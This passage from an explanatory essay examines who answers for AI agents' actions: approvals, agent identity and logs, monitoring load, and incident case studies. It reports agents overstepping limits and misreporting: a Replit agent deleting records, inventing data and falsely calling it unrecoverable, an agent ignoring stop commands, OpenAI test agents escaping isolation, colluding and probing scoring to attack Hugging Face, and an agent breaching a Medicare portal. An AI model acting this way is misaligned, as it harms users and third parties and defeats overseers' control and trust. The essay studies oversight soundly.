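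Reduced review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review found few problems, or automated reviewers caught the problems that people no longer did. But He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. They would also miss the copied customer records, because nobody needs to reverse a correct fix for a rounding error.

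This evidence comes from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its programmers chose when to start using the tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) provides similar evidence from a survey and interviews with 24 programmers who review a lot of code. Programmers reported that the number and size of AI-assisted changes, among other pressures, can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

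*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed changes with traceable AI involvement less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a small number of people who submit a great many changes, and that AI authorship may not be the direct cause. For its release approvals to be meaningful, a company may therefore need to limit how much any one person can submit, whether or not an agent wrote it.

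### What a signature can fairly mean

A signature on a plan shows that someone agreed to the goal and the general approach. It is fair to ask them about the steps the plan names and the consequences a careful reader with their knowledge would have foreseen. The retailer can ask the manager who approved deleting "inactive" customers why they didn't find out what "inactive" meant. It shouldn't treat the signature as consent to the agent using a password it found along the way, or to whatever it tried after an approved step failed. The signature is also weak evidence that the plan was sound, because people in the experiment readily trusted flawed plans.

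A signature on a release shows that someone had the chance to examine the finished work and let it through. Written comments or a separate test would show that they did examine it. Without such evidence, approval from reviewers as busy as those at the software company may mean little more than that nothing looked wrong. It doesn't cover actions that left no trace in the work. For the 2,000 copied records, the retailer should question whoever approved the transfer or set the permission that allowed it, and whoever decided that nobody needed to check the agent's logs.

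Neither kind of signature covers the combined effect of approvals that different people gave separately. Each reviewer in the backup example can answer for their own decision. The owner of the storage system answers for the loss of all the older copies, because the owner could have required one person to see both proposals.

A company can make an approval cover more of the agent's steps. It can limit the agent's permissions to the steps in the approved plan, as AWS's operations agent did in Classmethod's test, and attach a list of the agent's commands to each release. It can also have people approve a test of the outcome. Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind that nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the result.

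The test still has to be good. If the retailer's manager signs off on "no deleted customer has placed an order in the past five years", the deletion passes even though it removes the 300 contract holders. The condition "no deleted customer has paid us anything in the past year" would catch the mistake, even if nobody at the retailer remembered that repair contracts existed. A manager who signed that condition would have approved something much closer to an outcome.

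Many tasks, such as "make the website better", have no such test. Huang argues that an instruction like this gives the agent a licence instead of defining a task, and leaves open who should answer for what the agent then does. It seems reasonable to start with the person who gave the instruction, at least for how much they allowed the agent to do and whether anyone could undo its actions.

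## Who has answered when agents acted without approval

An investigator may need to start with the person who told an agent to "make the website better", but has to find that person first. That requires a separate identity for the agent, a record of who delegated what to it, a usable log and a named owner. In four well-known incidents from 2025 and 2026, it eventually became clear which company's agent had acted, but much less clear which person there, if anyone, had to answer for it.

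### Finding the person behind an action

If the retailer's agent deletes the customer records while logged in as an analyst, the log shows only that the analyst deleted them. It doesn't show whether the analyst typed the command, asked the agent for something else or was on holiday while the agent ran on a schedule. If the agent has its own identity, the log can record that the agent deleted the records on the analyst's behalf, using a permission that the infrastructure team granted in March for removing duplicates. An investigator can then ask the analyst about the request, the infrastructure team about the permission and the agent's owner about why nobody was watching.

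NIST's older catalogue of controls treats a program that runs under an employee's account as traceable to that employee. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that this doesn't work with agents. An agent that runs commands as the user may do things the user didn't understand or agree to, and the organisation then has trouble proving who did what. Security specialists call such proof non-repudiation, because it stops people from plausibly denying their own actions. The same problem arises when employees give an agent their password, or with long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who holds them. If three agents and a programmer all use one key, the log doesn't show which of them used it.

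NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. It is also wary of adding more approval prompts, because people who see too many start approving without checking, which makes a record of who clicked "allow" weak proof that they authorised the action.

Official guidance on building such a system is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, sought public comment on how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. After more than 600 responses, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI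 agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal and temporary access, and have its actions recorded where it can't alter them. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

The project also starts with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. These are the hardest to trace, because the organisation whose system they enter didn't give them an identity and may not know they are agents.

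### Chains of agents and inherited access

Agents often pass work to other agents, and the link to a person can get lost. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives who help govern AI at their companies. One worry in the interviews was inherited permissions. An agent usually runs with the access of the employee who created it. A hospital manager with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague could then get patient information by asking the agent, and the log would show an authorised account reading the data.

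Longer chains of delegation are harder to trace. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without getting the user's password. But according to NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, its methods for letting one actor act for another don't fully cover cases where agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. The retailer's service agent might ask a data agent to clean up an account, and the data agent might call a third agent to delete the duplicates. Unless each request carries the original permission, the third agent's log may name only the data agent, and nobody can check whether the first request covered a deletion.

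If the third agent belongs to another company, the retailer may not be able to see its log. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how much common governance they have. An organisation that runs every agent can set rules for all of them. Organisations that share a platform have to agree on the rules, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. As common governance decreases, the organisation that deployed the first agent has less power to trace or stop the others.

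Nearly everyone Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted to start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. This applies the older rule about system inventories to agents, but the rule is harder to follow when employees without technical training can create agents and some companies have thousands of them. Interviewees also wanted maps of which agents call which others, and records of the permissions an agent had when it made a decision.

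In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions, and 80.2% said the same of automated safeguards that block agents. These figures measure what executives want. Elsayed and Jones also work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Figures on what companies have are harder to find. Huang writes that only 28% of companies can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but doesn't name a source.

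### From a log to an answer

Even a perfect log doesn't oblige anyone to explain or repair anything. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose seven questions that follow a single action from permission to remedy:

1. **Permission:** who delegated the action, what did the permission cover and when did it expire?
2. **Action:** which step had the serious consequence, and which data or account did it affect?
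3. **Trace:** what evidence connects the request to the effect, and who can see it?
4. **Checkpoint:** what makes the agent pause before that step, and who can approve or reject it?
5. **Validation:** what checks the action, how independent is the check, and can it stop the action?
6. **Recovery:** what can the organisation undo, repair or compensate for, and how quickly?
7. **Contestation:** who can challenge the action, who reviews the challenge and what remedy can follow?

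A company can do well on the first few questions and badly on the last. The retailer may have a complete record of how its agent deleted 300 contract holders. But a customer who calls because nobody came to repair the boiler can't see that record and has no reason to suspect an agent, and the employee who answers finds no customer by that name.

Shi and DiFranzo applied similar criteria to 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40 of them, and the records of its actions were clear in 37. Only six made clear where the checkpoints came, four how independent the checks were, two how to recover from a mistake and one how to challenge an action. Many others mentioned these things without enough detail. The sample wasn't random, one person did most of the classification, and there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in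 a research paper on programming agents. Outsiders usually can't tell from the documents whether companies have these controls, but the count doesn't show that companies lack them.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, to build a prototype on top of a contacts database. He had given it written limits, some in capital letters. Huang, citing *Fortune*, writes that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up 4,000 user records and falsely told Lemkin that the lost data was unrecoverable.

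Lemkin had authorised the agent to build software and told it what not to do, but no software enforced those instructions. Requiring his approval before the deletion would have given him a chance to refuse, as would a database account without permission to delete.

The false answer about recovery is a good reason to keep logs that don't depend on the agent's own account. If Lemkin had believed the answer, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

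Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility on X within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. It did all this without a court or regulator forcing it to. But Lemkin was a well-known investor who had described the events publicly as they happened, and a customer without an audience might have waited longer.

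The weakness seen at Replit later appeared in another agent, OpenClaw. A researcher at Meta asked it to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. The researcher had the information and authority to stop it, but it kept deleting messages after she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to end the program by hand.

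### Amazon's 13-hour outage

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's programming agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. Programmers had let the agent make changes to a system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as its user and that nobody else had to approve the change, although a second person would normally have done so.

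In a public reply, Amazon instead blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any programming tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected a single service, which helps customers track their costs, in one region. Afterwards, it required peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Somebody gave the agent too much access, and the agent then chose a drastic solution. Amazon's version explains why the deletion was possible but not why the agent chose it. A programmer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but most programmers would probably have looked for a smaller fix first.

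Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to attribute the problem to a user's mistake rather than to the product. Blaming the programmer could put them in Elish's moral crumple zone, especially if Amazon had encouraged its staff to use the agent. To judge whether that would be fair, we would need to know who set the permissions and whether the programmer could see how broad they were. Amazon's new peer review suggests that the company saw more to fix than one person's carelessness.

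Amazon answered for the outage as a company, by explaining what happened and changing its procedures. It didn't say publicly whether it had disciplined anyone.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had authorised them to attack targets inside the test, but a large group instead got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

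METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity seemed aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

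The test environment's isolation was the checkpoint that failed. Approving each action would hardly have been practical at this scale, because one person would need more than 580 hours to read the exchanges at 30 seconds per message or file. However, OpenAI could have used automated alarms, and a person could have shut down the whole test without reading every message.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had been public for four days before OpenAI connected it with its agents, and an outsider would have had even less chance of doing so.

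OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside METR's report and one by the safety organisation Redwood Research. It had also paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These delays presumably cost OpenAI money, but it imposed them on itself and decided when to end them.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In Bovens's terms, the Senate and the FTC are both forums that can demand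 explanations, and the FTC can also seek penalties. Opening an inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In an earlier breach that came to light later, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026 and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

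Nobody had authorised the agent to get past a website's access controls. It had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. That failure would have been a natural point to require the agent to stop and ask, so that a person could say that public data would do.

Most of the criticism concerned what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
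|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

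The first delay occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the breach until it went back over what it described as billions of test and training runs. The 29 days between its internal record and the email are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew about the breach. It also sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. Services Australia and the rest of the government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

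OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, about a week before the company formally told the government about the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

The government made the incident public in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised how OpenAI had handled it (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Altman conceded to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC. This concession falls short of accepting legal liability. OpenAI also postponed a new model a few days after the disclosure, citing safety concerns.

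According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report. Voluntary reporting seriously weakens any system of accountability, because a parliament or regulator can question only the companies that come forward.

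The breach had almost no legal consequences. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia or another agency could presumably have reported one. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that. It also reports that OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences for the breach, which Albanese called minor.

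On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it didn't release the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further and said reporting would be mandatory. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, which should encourage reporting but could also make a breach cheaper for them.

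Albanese also promised a regulator that could examine AI models and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Officials are considering a new criminal offence for companies whose models do harm if the companies didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know "the computer was loaded".

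### What each company had to do

The four cases differ in which checkpoint was missing and in what followed:

| Case | What people had authorised | What was missing or failed | Who accepted responsibility | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building a prototype within written limits | Enforced limits on the live database | Replit's chief executive | Apology, refund, separate databases |
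| Amazon | Changes to a system | A second person's approval, and narrower permissions | Amazon, which blamed user error | Mandatory peer review |
| Hugging Face | Attacks inside a test | Isolation of the test | OpenAI | Paused training; Senate and FTC inquiries |
| Medicare | Research on medical spending | Usual safeguards, and a stop after refused access | OpenAI, which conceded problems with its protocols | Planned laws; no police investigation |

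Repair is the most common consequence, and the one companies have most reason to choose themselves, since they want their products to work. In the Medicare case, the victim had to do some of the repair, as Services Australia's own staff had to examine and secure the portal.

Replit is the only one of the three companies known to have offered money to the person affected. Compensation for lost data or time could be much more than a refund of what a customer paid for a service. For the two OpenAI breaches, it might include the hours that staff at Hugging Face and Services Australia spent investigating.

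Companies rarely disclose how they discipline staff. A manager at any of these companies may have lost a bonus or a job, or an employee may have taken the blame unfairly. Without knowing whether either happened, the public can't judge whether the right person answered.

These cases can't show how often someone answers for an agent's actions. Each became public because a customer wrote about it, employees spoke to a newspaper, a victim disclosed it or the company decided to report it. If publicity makes an apology more likely, accountability looks stronger in these cases than it is overall. On the other hand, companies may settle many small incidents with a quick refund or a talk with the programmer, and nobody outside hears of them.

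### Which view each case supports

Replit's case fits the view that existing accountability carries over. The company answered for what its product did, even though no employee had chosen the deletion, much as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. Amazon's case also supports this view where the company is concerned. Its explanation relies entirely on the old rules, saying that somebody misconfigured an account and that the company corrected its procedures. Neither company argued that the agent itself was responsible, an argument that AB 316 would now bar in a Californian court.

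Both cases support the conditional view of individuals' responsibility. Lemkin had forbidden what the agent did and had no checkpoint at which to stop it, so blaming him for the deletion would be unreasonable, although he could have chosen a safer setup. The Amazon programmer's share of the blame depends on whether they knew how much the agent could do.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest support for the conditional view. No employee could have reviewed every step that 1,200 agents took, so it would make little sense to blame whoever was on duty for missing a particular message. OpenAI's leaders should answer instead, because they decided to test the agents' ability to attack computer systems and were responsible for making sure that the test was isolated and that someone would notice if it wasn't.

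No person or company has paid a penalty for the Medicare breach, but people made choices that a forum could question them about. OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach outside websites, and then took 29 days to report a breach it knew about. The case is therefore poor support for the view that nobody is properly responsible. There was no duty to report the breach, and no authority had to follow up.

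A narrower version of the third view still holds. If the offence of breaking into a computer requires someone to have intended it, there may be nobody to convict, because the agent's task was only to research medical spending. Australia's proposed offence avoids this difficulty because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone meant the agent to break in. The prosecutor would instead have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps, which is close to the test under the conditional view.

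## How far current practice is from unattended operation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were doing research and tests for OpenAI. Most agents do more ordinary work, such as writing code, and people have stopped approving many of the steps in that work too. This is still some way from unattended operation, in which an agent completes a task and its work takes effect without a person approving anything. An agent can run all night and still leave its changes for someone to accept or reject in the morning.

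The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which report on their own products and staff. Both companies sell agents, and outsiders can check very little of what they publish.

### Prompts that users had already switched off

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

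Most of these users had very broad rules. About 5% of all users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data. Only 1% or 2% of all users had rules that were all narrow, such as permission to run one particular test.

The two headline figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't measure how risky the work was. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping the prompts may be sensible.

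### How automated review became the default

Anthropic's answer was to make auto mode, with its automated check, the normal setting. It did this in stages:

- **7 August 2026:** Anthropic announced the change and stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses.
- **14 August:** New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to start in auto mode. Users who had chosen a different default might get a one-time question about switching, and nothing changed for those whose administrator had fixed the setting.
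- **22 October:** Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on these plans the following week.

In August, auto mode was still optional for Enterprise customers and for customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. The October update still describes the Enterprise change as upcoming and says administrators will get an email first, so Enterprise customers apparently hadn't been switched by then. Their administrators can already turn auto mode on for everyone or disable it.

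Under the new default, programmers who used to read every prompt are closer to unattended operation, while those who had switched the prompts off get more review than before. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules while it is on, so a Python command no longer gets through automatically.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

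### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at what people do once they stop approving each step. It used data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but for agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, they took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, which they couldn't join into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying records to correct its classifications.

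Claude Code's median stretch of work, from starting to stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

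These two findings are consistent, because someone who approves every command can refuse the next one and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a shop's payment code. She could approve 40 commands one at a time and never see their combined effect. She would supervise the work better than that if she approved none, but looked at the changes every few minutes and stopped the agent when it started to rewrite the tax calculation.

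The study doesn't show that most experienced users work like this. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical about the same figures and emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at a 9% interruption rate, about ten in eleven stretches of work ran uninterrupted. Many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

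The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least five a day. People who used the agent that often might have trusted it more, or given it harder work, from their first week.

The agent's own questions are another form of supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic accepts that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. The retailer's agent, for example, would have had no reason to ask about repair contracts.

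Among the customers' own agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on simple ones (87%), probably in part because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

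About 27% of the tool calls had no apparent human involvement. The real share could be higher, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It could also be lower, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. These findings are broadly similar to those of Pan and colleagues' survey, in which most agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, both sets of figures are from before auto mode became the default.

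### Where people still step in

Companies that let agents run for hours often have a person review the work at the end. Engineers on Adobe's merchandising team use an agent in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, then review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Nobody was likely to interrupt it during those seven hours, but a person still had to approve the code.

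Some users also still approve certain actions themselves. Zhou goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a payroll software company, checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. Gusto also runs some jobs entirely without supervision, such as compiling daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira, but a mistake in those notes would usually do little harm.

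Vorwerck wrote about satisfied customers for the company that sells the product, so these customers may be more careful than most. Their examples show that companies can combine long agent runs with human review, but not how many do.

Even at Anthropic, which develops Claude, the AI hadn't reached the top level of automation in any part of the work the company measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At the top level, it would find a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put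 it into use without anyone involved.

Anthropic based this measure on Slack messages and other internal records, so it could miss supervision that nobody wrote down, or count someone who barely looked as supervising. METR provided a partial outside check, working with Anthropic from August to October with access to unreleased results and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although these might soon matter more. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

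OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how long each task its researchers gave to agents would have taken a person. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so a sizeable share, perhaps close to half, succeeded without any. These figures exclude tasks that failed or had an unclear outcome, and an automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

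Outside these companies, most people seem to stay in charge of the general direction. Researchers at Stanford University analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using a tool that Anthropic provided. In nearly three-quarters of them, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In over half, the person handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. But setting the direction gives a person less control than approving the steps. The retailer's manager also set the direction when they asked for inactive customers to be deleted.

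### What one person can check

People's time now seems to limit what agents can do. Anthropic's own agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarises a company report from October 2026. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck by June.

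Someone who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day without a break. An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 2,880 actions in the same time, so it would need three full-time reviewers. If the agent spent 80% of its time waiting for people, it would take only 576 actions and one person could review them all, but the company would lose much of the speed it was paying for.

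A company can reduce the load by having people review less:

| What the reviewer checks | Reviews per day | Time at 30 seconds each | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,880 | 24 hours | Whatever a single action doesn't reveal |
| Actions in groups of 10 | 288 | 2.4 hours | Details within each group |
| A random 5% of actions | 144 | 1.2 hours | The other 95% |
| Irreversible actions only (0.8%) | 23 | 12 minutes | Every reversible action |

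Grouping actions saves time only if the reviewer reads less about each one. Thirty seconds for a group of ten leaves three seconds per action. If the reviewer spends 100 seconds on each group, the work fills the whole day again. A summary such as "updated ten supplier records" is quick to read, but it can hide the one record that now has a fraudster's bank details. Grouping can also reveal a pattern that the reviewer wouldn't see in single actions, such as ten refunds to the same customer.

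Sampling catches repeated mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a day, a reviewer who checks a random 5% of its actions has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reviewers usually check the sample after the actions have taken effect, so they can prevent later mistakes but not the ones they find.

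Reviewing only irreversible actions saves the most time, and stopping the agent before it acts matters most for these actions. The 0.8% figure comes from Anthropic's study, in which software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. A customer service agent might send an email in every fifth action, which would mean 576 reviews a day, or almost five hours at thirty seconds each. Thirty seconds is also very little time for a decision that nobody can undo. At ten minutes each, the 23 daily reviews at the 0.8% rate would take nearly four hours, so one person could oversee about two such agents.

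Reversible actions don't always stay reversible. A retailer can correct a wrong price on its website at any time, but customers may already have ordered at that price. Somebody also has to classify the actions correctly. Deleting a database that has a backup may look reversible, but another agent could delete the backup.

Anthropic runs agents at a much larger scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that its monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. At 30 seconds each, reading a billion decisions would take about 34,000 people working eight hours every day of the month.

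Software does nearly all of this checking instead. One system examines every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. Another looks for problems afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Even at an hour each, reading 50 transcripts would take one person only a little more than a full-time week. But the readers depend on software to rank the cases correctly, and the figures don't show how many of the other 99,950 deserved a person's attention. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators might be able to estimate how many deserving cases were missed by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that no person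 saw.

### Who answers when there was no approval

Suppose the retailer stops requiring approval for deletions and lets its agent clean up the customer records every night. If the agent deletes the contract holders' records, nobody will have answered a prompt or signed a plan. The retailer can still ask who decided to deploy the agent, who set its limits and who kept it running.

The manager who deployed the agent should be able to show why the job was suitable, for instance that the agent had done it correctly on a copy of the database and that someone could restore the records. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and the developer chose to let this agent delete records without asking.

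Limits on an agent's actions matter more when no one approves those actions. If the infrastructure team had capped the agent at 100 deletions a night, it would have needed 120 nights to delete all 12,000 records. It would have removed two or three of the 300 contract holders a night on average, and the first complaints could have arrived while most of them were still in the database. Whoever allowed unlimited deletions should have to explain that choice, even though they approved none of the deletions.

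The decision to keep an agent running is the easiest to overlook, because it requires no action. If a customer complains in the second week and the agent is still deleting records in the fifth, someone should have connected the two, but the complaint may have gone to customer service while the agent belonged to another department. The retailer could have the agent's permission expire every 30 days unless its owner looks at the results and renews it. Renewal could also become a routine click, but one decision a month is much easier to take seriously than 2,880 a day.

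Default settings make it less clear who decided to let an agent act without approval. A programmer who has never chosen a permission mode now gets auto mode, after a notice in the product. If the agent then does harm that a prompt might have prevented, responsibility is hard to assign because Anthropic chose the default, the programmer could have switched it off, and on a company plan an administrator could have done so for everyone. The promised email to Enterprise administrators could matter, because a recipient would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know people had stopped approving the agent's actions.

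Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand, weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. That is easy to apply to a session he started himself that morning, but harder to apply to an agent that still runs every night on a schedule set by someone who left the company a year ago. The company can avoid this by giving whoever takes over a job a list of the agents that come with it and having them decide whether each should keep running.
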